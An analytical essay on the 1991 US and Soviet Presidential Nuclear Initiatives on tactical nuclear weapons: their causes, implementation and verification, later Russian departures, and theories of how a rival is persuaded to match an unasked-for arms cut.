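Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, thought a Soviet Union with a weak central government was better than one that broke up violently, so they had a reason to give Gorbachev a success. Bush was also eager to make progress while Gorbachev was still his partner. Cheney disagreed, and at the council meeting of 5 September he was the strongest advocate of encouraging the Soviet Union to break up quickly. This may partly explain his doubts about further nuclear cuts, since he had little interest in a joint project that would support the central government. But he had objected to Powell's plan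 for the shells even before the coup.

The way the Pentagon drafted the package fits this motive less well. The officers who chose the weapons spent little time on the package's purpose, and Cheney's civilian staff added the explicit challenge to Moscow only late in the drafting. If the aim had been to secure Soviet warheads from the beginning, the first draft would probably have asked the Soviet Union to secure some. Bush and Scowcroft most likely had this aim, while the officers worked on the simpler question of what American forces could do without.

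The concern certainly existed by the day of the broadcast. When Bush telephoned Gorbachev, he proposed talks on the safe dismantling and control of warheads, and the Pentagon's fact sheets listed the same subjects for cooperation. Ten days later in Moscow, Bartholomew warned representatives of four republics that trying to take control of the weapons "would be costly in terms of political access and leverage".

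Both governments had planned to use their unwanted weapons as bargaining chips. Curtin's officers at first wanted to hold weapons back for later trades. According to the American intelligence memorandum, the Soviets had hoped to exchange their large numerical lead in ground-launched weapons for cuts in Western aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs. The coup largely explains why each side gave up these weapons without negotiating anything in return, because it made a long negotiation look dangerous to both. Bush could not be sure that Gorbachev would still be in power at the end of one, and Gorbachev could not rely on the republics.

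### Did it take a gambler?

Fuhrmann and Early (2008), in *Following START*, give Bush himself a larger role. They compared what five theories of foreign policy would have predicted about nuclear arms control at the end of the Cold War with what happened. Realism and neorealism explain policy mainly by the pursuit of power and the balance of power between states. The bureaucratic politics model explains it by bargaining among departments. Expected utility theory and prospect theory describe how a person chooses when the outcome is uncertain.

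In expected utility theory, a decision maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and will usually take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Most people would rather take a certain $100 than toss a coin for $200 or nothing. But when the choice is between losing $100 for certain and tossing a coin to lose either $200 or nothing, most toss the coin.

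Fuhrmann and Early conclude that fully understanding the PNIs requires looking at Bush, and that prospect theory best explains his decision. A rough application of the theory to the autumn of 1991 starts at the end of July, when Bush signed START with a stable Soviet government. If he took that as his reference point, the situation after the coup was already a loss, and waiting would probably make it worse. A bold move with an uncertain outcome would then appeal to him more than in calmer times.

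There is good evidence that Bush mattered. Pentagon officials bargained over the shells but remained deadlocked until the president asked for proposals. In October Bartholomew stressed to Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, that the initiative had been spontaneous and personal. Bartholomew had reason to say this because he wanted a generous reply, but his description matches the American accounts of how the idea arose in Maine.

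It is much harder to show that Bush had an unusual appetite for risk. Fuhrmann and Early say that the United States took significant risks, and it did take some. Moscow might have accepted the cuts and done nothing in return, and Bartholomew worried about a backlash from the American right. But if the ground-launched weapons had no remaining military use, Bush would have lost little by destroying them even if Gorbachev had refused to follow. Where the weapons might still have been useful, Bush hedged. He kept the bombs in Europe and about half the naval warheads, and the Pentagon noted in its briefing sheet that the bombers could go back on alert if needed.

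A cautious president could therefore have made the same choice. The coup had made it more valuable to act quickly, and the end of the Warsaw Pact meant the United States would lose less by giving up the weapons, so expected utility theory predicts the same choice as prospect theory. Telling the two apart would require evidence that Bush thought the odds were poor and went ahead anyway. His call to Gorbachev on the morning of the speech suggests that he expected a positive response, though he had made the decision by then.

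### Why Moscow followed

Gorbachev had been asking for much of this for years. In 1987, while negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he had proposed abolishing short-range nuclear weapons as well. The Soviets raised naval arms control with the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in February 1988, and Gorbachev raised it again with Bush at their Malta summit in 1989. The Americans refused each time. In October 1991, Bartholomew told the republics' representatives that the United States had now conceded what Moscow had long wanted on naval weapons.

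The Soviet military was suspicious at first. Gorbachev reviewed the American proposals on 27 September with a group that included Vladimir Lobov, chief of the General Staff, and Viktor Karpov, a veteran arms negotiator. Chernyaev, who was there, complained in his diary that the military men saw a plan to "deceive and humiliate us". He thought their habit of examining exact numbers and balances prevented real progress, but he eventually persuaded them. Gorbachev kept them in the room while he spoke to Bush.

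Soviet generals opposed giving up land-based missiles with several warheads, but they saw the value of bringing tactical nuclear weapons back from republics on the verge of independence, especially Ukraine. There had already been a reported attempt to seize nuclear weapons in Azerbaijan, and the Soviet military had been moving warheads out of Eastern Europe and areas of civil unrest before Bush's announcement.

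In the Director of Central Intelligence's memorandum of November 1991, the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies judged that Gorbachev's need to answer Bush generously and his worry about the warheads in the republics probably mattered more to him than military considerations. They thought that destroying the artillery shells and missile warheads would remove most of the tactical warheads outside Russia.

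They also suggested why Gorbachev promised to destroy all of these weapons rather than only some. The leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan resented the prospect of Russia acquiring every Soviet warhead. Bringing the warheads to Russia without destroying them would have enlarged Russia's arsenal at its neighbours' expense. A promise to destroy them may have made the republics more willing to give them up. The naval pledges are consistent with this explanation. Gorbachev offered to destroy only some of the naval weapons unless Washington destroyed all of its own. By the memorandum's count, 198 of the 224 nuclear-capable submarines and 120 of the 158 surface ships belonged to Russia, so there was less need to reassure the other republics.

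The weapons had also lost much of their military purpose for the Soviet Union. Soviet planners had assigned them to a deep offensive into Western Europe, which no longer made sense once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Soviet troops were going home. Soviet theorists had argued since the mid-1980s that new conventional weapons could be as destructive as battlefield nuclear ones. The Soviet navy, however, still put nuclear warheads on some of its ships and on every submarine on routine patrol.

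Gorbachev's personal position mattered too. The coup had left him with little power at home, where Yeltsin had popular support, but he still had close relationships with foreign leaders. The National Security Archive (2016) describes the American proposals as an opening for him both at home and abroad. His aide Andrei Grachev later wrote that they gave Gorbachev a chance to act again as the head of a nuclear superpower. According to Chernyaev, Gorbachev's staff hurried the televised reply so that it would not look as though the Americans had ordered it. In the paper he gave Bush at the end of October, Gorbachev pointed out that the Soviet measures went further than the American ones.

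Historians can easily overstate this motive. The November memorandum puts nuclear security first, but the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, a teaching page with extracts from the memorandum, says that the speed and scope of Gorbachev's reply were mainly for American benefit, because he needed to restore his credentials as a leader. The two motives also supported each other, because Gorbachev had a better claim to control the warheads if Washington treated him as the person to talk to about them. The October paper describes a new committee, with members from Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, to oversee the cuts.

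### The Soviet savings

The Soviet economy was in crisis, and Gorbachev was asking the West for help. The White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991) records that, near the end of the call on 27 September, he mentioned that he had that day sent the British prime minister detailed figures on Soviet debt for the G7. Neither president linked the debt to the nuclear proposals during the call.

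Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who specialised in the defence industry, estimated in his *Reference on expected reductions of defense allocations* (1991) that the cuts would save a net 11,033 million roubles, with gross savings of 12,150 million and costs of 1,117 million. Little of this came from tactical weapons. Destroying them and ending their production would apparently save 1,758 million roubles and cost 960 million, a net saving of about 800 million, or 7 percent of the total. The largest item, 4,700 million, seems to be the planned cut of 700,000 troops, which Bush had not asked for.

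Kataev's table is dated 19 October, two weeks after Gorbachev's speech, so Gorbachev cannot have relied on its figures, though he may well have had a general idea that disarmament would save money. The figures also show that destroying warheads was expensive. If money had been the main concern, storing the warheads might have been cheaper for the first few years.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

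On the American side, the best-supported cause is that the ground-launched weapons were no longer useful. Powell had tried to scrap them before the coup, and NATO had already offered to bargain them away. The next best supported is the coup, which explains why Bush acted in September and without negotiating. Bush's intervention is almost as well supported as a cause, because the Pentagon had been unable to agree without it. The pressure from allies was real, but the evidence for it relies more on Scowcroft's later account. The budget explains the cancelled strategic programmes and very little else. The evidence that Bush was unusually willing to take risks is the weakest.

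The best-supported explanation for the Soviet decision is that Moscow wanted to keep control of its warheads. American analysts put this reason first at the time, the Soviet generals accepted it although they distrusted Bush, and the withdrawals had begun before Bush made his offer. Gorbachev's need for standing is the second-best explanation, and two of his aides provide good evidence for it. The declining military value of the weapons made the decision easier, but it had not been enough to produce it earlier, when Moscow still hoped to trade them. Saving money is the weakest of the four explanations.

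It is less clear how much the Soviet cuts were a response to Bush. According to the November memorandum, nuclear security was a top priority in Moscow before the American announcement. Without Bush's offer, the memorandum says, the Soviet leadership would probably have used the prospect of talks with Washington as another argument for keeping the weapons under central control. Bush's speech therefore probably changed the speed and form of Moscow's actions. It pressed Soviet leaders to answer quickly and encouraged them to promise to destroy warheads instead of bargaining over aircraft and launchers.

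The history of 1991 cannot show how far that influence went, because nearly all the causes were present at once and pushed in the same direction. Both sides had surplus weapons, both worried about the safety of the Soviet arsenal, and both leaders wanted the exchange to succeed. We cannot know whether Gorbachev would still have replied in eight days if one of these conditions had been missing. The case also gives no direct evidence on whether a rival would reciprocate by giving up weapons it still valued, since each side's proposals failed on most of the weapons the other wanted to keep.

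## Were the 1991 pledges kept, and could anyone tell?

Both governments carried out most of what they had promised, though years later than planned. The American part is fairly well documented. For the Russian part, outsiders have relied mainly on Moscow's announcements and on intelligence that can detect large movements of weapons but can't count the warheads in a bunker.

Both sides withdrew their weapons quickly. According to Corin, the Russian military had brought its tactical weapons home from all other countries by the spring of 1992. By July the United States had removed its tactical weapons from South Korea and, apart from air-delivered bombs, from Europe. The newly independent republics had their own reasons to monitor the Russian withdrawal, so it is probably the best-documented part of how the Soviet pledges were carried out.

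Destroying the warheads took much longer. Sokov, a former Soviet arms negotiator, and Potter, an American nonproliferation scholar, report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the United States planned to finish in 1998, extended the deadline twice and finished in 2003. They attribute the delay mainly to funding and the limited capacity of American dismantlement plants. The weapons had left the active forces long before. Koch reports that the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994, the fastest large cut in its history. Those totals include strategic warheads, so the tactical pledges account for only part of the fall.

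Even the American figures don't quite match. Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher whose work Corin summarises, found that the United States had promised to destroy its whole stock of 850 warheads for the Lance missile. Government documents later showed that it had dismantled 1,170 Lance warheads by the autumn of 1997. The larger figure may include warheads that the Army had retired before Bush's speech. Destroying more warheads than promised doesn't break the pledge, but a shortfall of the same size would have been just as hard to explain from public documents.

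Russia's original deadline for carrying out its pledges was 2000. At a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, its delegation reported that Russia had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. In April 2004, at a meeting to prepare the next conference, Russian diplomats described the work as "almost complete" and blamed limited funds and technical capacity for the delay. The unfinished category was warheads for ground-launched weapons, the centre of the 1991 exchange. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, head of the directorate that looks after Russia's nuclear warheads, said that Russia had destroyed all the warheads in this category.

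Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia most likely finished about four years after the United States, which would be around 2007. Without inspections, Washington could rely only on the general's statement and its own intelligence.

### Why the totals differ

Corin writes that the PNIs withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, while Sokov and Potter write that the initiatives reduced the two arsenals by at least 25,000. The difference is larger than the entire American tactical arsenal of 1991.

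Most of the gap seems to come from different starting and finishing counts. Handler estimated that the American arsenal fell from 7,165 tactical weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. He put the Soviet arsenal at 15,000 to 21,700 in 1991 and the Russian arsenal at 3,590 in 2001. If the Soviet Union began with 15,000, the two sides together cut 16,905 weapons, almost exactly Corin's total.

Sokov and Potter use a higher starting figure of almost 22,000 Soviet weapons, from the Russian arms control scholar and parliamentarian Alexei Arbatov. They also cite independent estimates that about 2,000 Russian weapons were operational in the early 2000s. Combined with Handler's American figures, these numbers give a total cut of about 25,500. But Sokov and Potter think Russia still had about 5,000 tactical warheads then, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Counting only dismantled warheads therefore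 gives a smaller total.

The same problem affects Russia's main claim about its own record. Since 2004, Russian officials have regularly said that the country has cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent, without giving the starting number. American intelligence analysts thought in November 1991 that the Soviet Union might have as few as 7,500, and a 75 percent cut from that figure would leave 1,875. The same percentage cut from Handler's upper estimate would leave 5,425. The claim is consistent with both, so readers can't work out from it how many weapons Russia kept.

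Verkhovtsev added in 2007 that the cut went beyond what was promised, which he put at 64 percent. Outsiders can't check this either. The promised share differed by class of weapon, so the overall percentage depends on how many weapons were in each class, and Moscow never published those numbers.

### What did "central storage" mean?

Bush and Gorbachev both promised "central storage" for the naval weapons they kept, but neither defined the term. American officials took it to mean sites far from the bases where ships, submarines and aircraft operate. Russian officials meant any depot belonging to the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which Verkhovtsev led. Some of these depots could be on military bases, including the home ports of ships able to carry the weapons. Koch also thinks the Russians meant that the directorate would control the warheads instead of the navy, army or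 air force.

Storage in each sense protects against a different danger. Having a separate directorate hold the warheads makes it harder for a ship's captain or a mutinous garrison to get hold of one. Both governments were worried about such a loss of control in 1991. Storing the warheads far from the fleet gives a rival some warning, because crews must bring them to port before a ship can load them, and satellites may notice the convoys. If the depot is inside the port, there might be very little to notice. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia no longer deployed tactical weapons on ships and submarines but could do so "if necessary", and that nobody should doubt it.

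The ambiguity also made it impossible to say whether Russia had kept this promise. If American analysts found that a Russian naval base still held nuclear torpedoes, they could report in good faith that Russia had broken its pledge. Russian officials could reply, also in good faith, that the torpedoes were in central storage.

A negotiated text would probably have exposed the difference. START's drafters wrote a long list of definitions to avoid such surprises. A similar text on tactical weapons could have named each storage site, set a minimum distance from bases with nuclear-capable ships or aircraft, and required notice before warheads left. The two sides would have discovered their disagreement as soon as the Americans asked for the list of sites. They might not have resolved it, since Russia was short of money and new depots are expensive, but Washington would have known in 1991 what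 Moscow was promising.

The two governments didn't need a full treaty to clarify where the stored warheads would go. Bartholomew's team could have asked during the October talks in Moscow, and a short written answer might have been enough.

### The reports stop

The two sides had agreed to exchange progress reports. According to Koch, the reports were detailed at first, but Russia's became less and less informative until the exchange stopped. Within a year or two of the pledges, American officials seriously doubted whether Russia was carrying them out.

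A more modest exchange began in 1997 through a new forum for NATO and Russia. Its members shared the percentages by which they had cut their weapons, but not the underlying numbers. Both exchanges depended on goodwill, and NATO's war over Kosovo ended the later one in 1999, when reliable information would have been especially useful. A treaty would not necessarily have prevented this. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped the data exchanges the treaty required.

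In October 2004, six months after Russian diplomats had described the work as almost complete, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the PNIs a goodwill gesture and not an obligation. Moscow no longer considered itself bound. Yet if Sokov and Potter are right about the dates, Russia kept destroying ground-launched warheads for another two or three years. They think the statement changed Russia's tone and preference but did not reverse the reductions.

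Then, in February 2018, the Russian Foreign Ministry responded to a new American nuclear policy document by saying that the initiatives were not legally binding but "remain fully relevant for us today". Sokov and Potter found no obvious reason for the change. Later that year, Koch noted that several Russian officials had denied that the PNIs were still politically binding, while the United States still considered them so. Many Russian officials reportedly disliked the PNIs because they were a reminder of a time when Russia was weak.

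Russia's statements about the pledges were a poor guide to what it was doing. It continued the cuts after disowning the pledges, and its 2018 reaffirmation gave no new information about the weapons. A government that renounces a promise therefore won't necessarily rearm at once, and a rival can't learn much from hearing that the promise still stands.

### How much has either side reversed?

The most likely Russian departure from the pledges concerns ground-launched missiles, whose nuclear warheads Gorbachev and Yeltsin both promised to eliminate. A 2024 State Department report to Congress, quoted in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), includes warheads for "dual-capable ground-launched missile systems" in Russia's stockpile. A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In the summer of 2024, Russian units with one such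 missile, the short-range Iskander, trained in an exercise for tactical nuclear forces. In 2018, Sokov and Potter saw no reason to think that the military had deployed Iskanders with nuclear warheads, but they could not rule it out.

If Russia now has nuclear warheads for the Iskander, it has broken the plain meaning of Gorbachev's pledge. Russia could still argue that he promised only to destroy the warheads that existed in 1991 and did not mention warheads for later missiles. Corin points out that the pledges left both sides legally free to develop new types of tactical weapon not mentioned in them.

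Russia has also moved to put tactical weapons back on foreign soil. In April 2024 President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said Russia had deployed "several dozen" nuclear weapons in his country. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites a 2025 statement by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that Russia was renovating a storage site there, preparing missiles and aircraft, and training Belarusian crews. Kristensen and colleagues judged in 2026 that a storage site was nearly finished. The 1991 pledges did not forbid basing weapons abroad, so none of this violates their wording, and the United States has kept bombs in Europe throughout. But it reverses one of the main benefits of the exchange, the return of Soviet warheads to Russia.

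The promise to keep tactical weapons off ships seems to have lasted better. Kristensen and colleagues think the Russian navy has about 767 tactical warheads, more than any other Russian service, but they have seen no sign that the military normally fits nuclear warheads to any of its tactical launchers. President Vladimir Putin said in December 2024 that Russia should keep its tactical nuclear forces "on constant alert", but it isn't clear whether he meant the launchers or the warheads.

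The United States has not brought back the ground-launched weapons it withdrew. The Navy kept its nuclear Tomahawk missiles in storage until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them. Washington had declined Gorbachev's 1991 offer to abolish naval tactical weapons on both sides, and it received nothing in return for retiring the Tomahawks.

The United States now plans to replace its retired nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. The first Trump administration proposed a new one in 2018, and the Biden administration tried to cancel it. Congress kept the programme going and in December 2023 passed a law requiring the missile to be ready by 2034. Bush had said that American ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances". Routine patrols with the new missile would contradict that statement, though developing it does not. Under Bush's wording, a future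 president could also say that circumstances are no longer normal.

### What outsiders can count

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, told Congress that Russia had up to 2,000 tactical nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, which produces the most widely used public estimates, put the number at about 1,794 but say they are not very confident in this figure. Nearly all the launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so counting launchers would exaggerate the number of warheads. Many of the warheads are also decades old and may no longer be in use.

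Their estimate had been 1,477 a year earlier. They raised it by more than 300, largely because Strategic Command had published its own total for the Russian arsenal, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. The increase did not come from any observed Russian build-up. The group warns that official and independent estimates often draw on each other, so agreement between them may be weaker evidence than it looks.

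| Date | Estimated Soviet or Russian tactical warheads | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7,500 to 15,000 | American intelligence |
| 1991 | 15,000 to 21,700 | Handler |
| 1991 | Almost 22,000 | Arbatov |
| 2001 | 3,590 | Handler |
| Early 2000s | About 5,000, including retired warheads | Sokov and Potter |
| 2026 | About 1,794, excluding retired warheads | Kristensen and colleagues |
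| 2026 | Up to 2,000 | US Strategic Command |

Russia's strategic forces are a useful comparison because a treaty, New START, covered them until February 2026. In September 2022, the last time Russia supplied data under the treaty, it declared 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers. Once Russia stopped sharing data, the State Department could no longer determine whether it was keeping to the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads, but still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above it. For Russia's tactical weapons, American intelligence agencies have given a range of 1,000 to 2,000.

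The State Department reached a similar judgement about tactical weapons in March 2026, finding no sign of a large-scale increase. American intelligence agencies can apparently rule out a big build-up without Russia's cooperation, but they can't tell whether Russia has kept Yeltsin's promise to destroy a third of one class of warhead and half of another.

The uncertainty has also fed suspicions that turned out to be wrong, or at least premature. Officials of the first Trump administration said in 2018 that Russia had increased its tactical arsenal over the previous decade, but Kristensen and colleagues think it had shrunk by about a third. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted significant growth in the Russian stockpile, mainly in tactical weapons, but this had not happened by March 2026. Regular inspections would have made both mistakes less likely. They would also have helped Russia, which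 has had no convincing way to show what it has destroyed.

### What followed from the exchange

The pledges created momentum for negotiations on weapons that neither side would give up alone. These led to START II, which would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads. The treaty never took effect, so it achieved less than the informal pledges, under which both governments went on destroying tactical warheads that no treaty covered.

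Bidgood and Revill also credit the PNIs with helping to prepare for American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security. Gorbachev accepted Bush's offer of talks about keeping warheads safe, although Koch thinks he wanted to discuss only technology, not sensitive procedures. The talks began that autumn. In December 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on the problem, under a law that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had sponsored. The resulting programme later supplied equipment such as secure containers and safer railway wagons.

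The August coup had alarmed Congress as well as Bush, so some American aid would probably have come without the PNIs. But the pledges gave the aid an immediate use, because Russia had promised to move and dismantle thousands of warheads and was short of money for the work.

The exchange did not produce a treaty on tactical weapons. According to Sokov and Potter, Gorbachev proposed in 1991 to negotiate a legally binding treaty with verification, but the Bush administration was not prepared to do so. The Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a future START III would deal with tactical weapons, but consultations ended in 2000 without result.

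Since the mid-1990s Russia, whose conventional forces were by then weaker than NATO's, has taken much the same position on tactical nuclear weapons as NATO did during the Cold War. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to seek verifiable cuts in tactical weapons. Russia has refused to negotiate limits and, according to the Congressional Research Service, describes the weapons as a way to offset American and NATO conventional superiority.

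The informal exchange may have made a treaty less likely by giving the United States most of what it wanted at once. Washington then had less reason to bargain over the rest while Moscow was still willing. Insisting on a treaty first would have been worse, because it would have delayed the withdrawals. But the two governments could have announced the cuts and then negotiated a treaty to record and check them. Gorbachev proposed roughly this, and the Bush administration chose not to try it.

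### A success, or an uncounted Russian advantage?

Sokov and Potter call the PNIs a success. They argue that the cuts were deeper than those under any treaty and that later quarrels between Washington and Moscow did not undo them. The officials Koch interviewed for an earlier study also considered the PNIs a success. They counted anything Moscow did in return as a gain, even if it did less than it had promised, because the American cuts had never depended on a Soviet reply.

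Sceptics reply that both countries would have made these cuts anyway. Corin cites a 1999 statement by Arbatov that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete and been sent for dismantlement without any pledge, much as several kinds of American tactical weapon already had been. This is a good argument about the eventual size of the two arsenals but a weaker one about when the cuts happened, and in the winter of 1991 it mattered a great deal whether warheads left Ukraine within months or within ten years.

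Some American officials now object more to the weapons that Russia kept. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's numerical superiority in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", as Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reported. Russia has about nine times as many of these weapons as the United States, if the usual outside estimate of about 200 American bombs is right.

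This imbalance predates the PNIs. By Handler's figures, the Soviet Union had two to three times as many tactical weapons as the United States in 1991, and Russia had about twice as many in 2001. The ratio grew later, when the United States retired most of its remaining tactical weapons, including the Tomahawks, without asking for anything in return. In absolute terms, Russia's lead has shrunk from at least 7,800 weapons in 1991 to about 1,600 today.

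The complaint that nobody has counted the Russian weapons is stronger. American estimates of the arsenal still differ by as much as 1,000 warheads, five times the number of tactical weapons the United States has left. Better verification would have narrowed that range, but it could not have enforced a limit on the arsenal's size, because Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to destroy certain shares of their weapons without committing to stay below any particular number.

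## Why would a rival believe and match a step it did not ask for?

The Soviet generals who read Bush's offer in September 1991 suspected a trick. They had some reason to, because a government that hoped to disarm its rival while keeping its own weapons could have made much the same speech. Thirty years earlier, a psychologist and an economist had each worked out how a first mover might overcome this suspicion, and political scientists later modeled the problem mathematically.

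### Osgood's rules

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that rivals in an arms race imitated each other. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports him telling a disarmament group that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image" on the other side. He reasoned that rivals who copied hostile moves might also copy friendly ones. His evidence was a thin example from early 1961, when the Soviet Union and President Kennedy exchanged conciliatory gestures over American spy flights and each country's newspapers began to portray the other less harshly.

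In a book published the next year, Osgood turned the idea into a method he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, reprinted six of his ground rules. The first mover publicly announces each step before taking it and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The rival then knows what to look for and is less likely to mistake the step for a routine change.

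The announcement invites the rival to reply in some form but doesn't demand it. Horowitz treated this as the test of good faith in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1960s essay that was sympathetic to the idea but doubted its assumptions. He held that a step is not a genuine initiative if it comes with a demand for something in return. The first mover then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time, even if the rival ignores the early ones or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

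Osgood argued that, to protect its safety, the first mover must keep the means to retaliate and should widen its steps only as the rival matches them. Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that by 1980 Osgood had ten criteria, which gave much more attention than before to protecting a first mover whose rival defects.

Osgood also wanted the steps to be unpredictable to the rival and to range over science, culture, trade and law as well as weapons. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that Washington did not intend to strike first.

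Bidgood counts both Kennedy and Bush among the presidents who used GRIT, but Bush followed Osgood's method only in part. He surprised Moscow, announced his measures publicly, invited a reply and kept ample means to retaliate. However, Osgood's first mover starts small and builds up, while Bush put most of what he was willing to give into a single speech. The 1991 exchange is closer to what researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) called "reciprocal unilateral measures", which they had studied in 1990 and 1991 as a quicker substitute for treaties.

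### Schelling and bargaining by deed

Osgood hoped to change how the rivals saw each other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) thought they could cooperate without such a change. Enemies share some interests, such as avoiding a war that starts with a false alarm, and they can act on those interests while distrusting each other completely. He thought pretending to trust each other would even hinder cooperation.

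Schelling's main example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961. No signed document supported it, and neither side could inspect the other. Each side held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Schelling pointed out that treaties also depend mainly on this expectation for enforcement, so he counted the pause as arms control. He found similar restraints already in place: bombers on patrol stayed behind lines nobody had negotiated, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

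Political scientists call this tacit bargaining. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) defines it as trying to influence another state's choices through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges. It is bargaining rather than coercion because the result depends on both sides' voluntary behaviour. The PNIs were only partly tacit, since both presidents explained themselves at length on television and by telephone.

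Schelling argued that when rivals bargain without an agreed text, the limits they observe must be simple and should follow obvious lines, such as all versus none or land versus sea. A complete halt to nuclear testing is likely to last longer than a selective one, in which each side picks the explosive yields and altitudes that suit it and then has to guess whether the other's choice is equivalent. The first mover must also make its purpose plain so that the rival can work out what would count as a reply.

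The 1991 pledges fit this well: "destroy all" needed no interpretation, while "central storage" did.

Schelling also expected a package to be easier to accept than a single measure, because items that favor one side tend to offset items that favor the other. General Ladygin's objection to abolishing only land-based missiles with several warheads is an example of the resistance a single measure can meet.

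### What makes a step convincing

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a message costly and therefore believable. He can tie his hands by making a public commitment that his own people will punish him for breaking, or he can sink costs by spending money at the outset that he won't get back, for example on mobilising troops. Bush's broadcast tied his hands to some extent, and paying to dismantle warheads sinks costs.

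A state that shows restraint also gives up the advantage it could gain by exploiting its rival. This loss is harder to see, and it matters a good deal to an opportunist but not at all to a state with no wish to exploit anyone. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, bases a theory of reassurance on such differences. He shows that trustworthy rivals can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

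A step that requires sacrifice can make a responder more confident that the first mover is sincere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the responder initially gives a 30 percent chance that the first mover is sincere. A sincere party would take the step 90 percent of the time, and an opportunist would take it 20 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such first movers, 270 of the 300 sincere parties and 140 of the 700 opportunists would take the step. Since 270 of the 410 parties that take it are sincere, seeing the step should raise the responder's estimate from 30 percent to about 66 percent.

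If the step were instead a statement that is easy to make, 90 percent of sincere parties and 80 percent of opportunists would make it. The responder would then face one of 830 parties that made the statement, and the same 270 sincere parties would be only about 33 percent of them.

Suppose also that the responder gains 4 by matching if the first mover is sincere, loses 6 by matching if it is not, and gets zero by doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the first mover is sincere, matching is better on average than doing nothing when 4*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 60 percent.

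| Illustration | Costly step | Cheap statement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in sincerity beforehand | 30% | 30% |
| Sincere parties who would do it | 90% | 90% |
| Opportunists who would do it | 20% | 80% |
| Belief in sincerity afterwards | about 66% | about 33% |
| Average result of matching | gain of 0.6 | loss of 2.7 |
| Does the responder match? | Yes | No |

The responder matches only the costly step, and the margin is narrow. If 26 percent of opportunists would take that step instead of 20 percent, the responder's belief that the first mover is sincere would fall just short of the 60 percent needed to make matching worthwhile. Matching is also not worthwhile if the responder initially puts the chance that the first mover is sincere below 25 percent.

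Osgood's advice to keep going makes sense. A responder who starts out 10 percent confident that the initiator is sincere becomes 33 percent confident after one hard-to-fake step and 69 percent confident after a second. The last figure assumes that the second step is as hard to fake as the first, which is generous, since an opportunist who has already made one sacrifice to deceive may well make another.

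This reasoning makes 1991 look like a weaker example of successful signalling. Bush's most complete concession was to give up a class of weapons that had lost its military use, which an opportunist would also have done. His withdrawal of naval weapons was better evidence of sincerity, because some of his officers still valued them. But Moscow may not have needed much persuading, because it wanted its own warheads back from the republics and so stood to lose little by matching a false promise. If the possible loss in the illustration is 1 instead of 6, the responder does better by matching whenever it puts the chance that the promise is sincere above 20 percent, and it would match without any signal.

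### Tests in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. Each person played 30 rounds against a simulated partner. The partner cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten it used one of three strategies: GRIT, constant cooperation, or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. It cooperated in all of the last ten.

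Only GRIT drew a cooperative response, and it worked on the competitors as well as the cooperators. For a first mover, the more useful result is that constant cooperation failed, even though the partner in that group conceded as much as possible.

An earlier experiment with 48 people compared two handwritten notes from a simulated partner. In one, the partner promised to cooperate if the player did. In the other, the partner said it would cooperate because that was how both could score most. Players who received the unconditional note cooperated more. This supports Osgood's rule against demanding a reply. It is also consistent with Washington declining Gorbachev's conditional offers in 1991, though Washington had other reasons for doing so.

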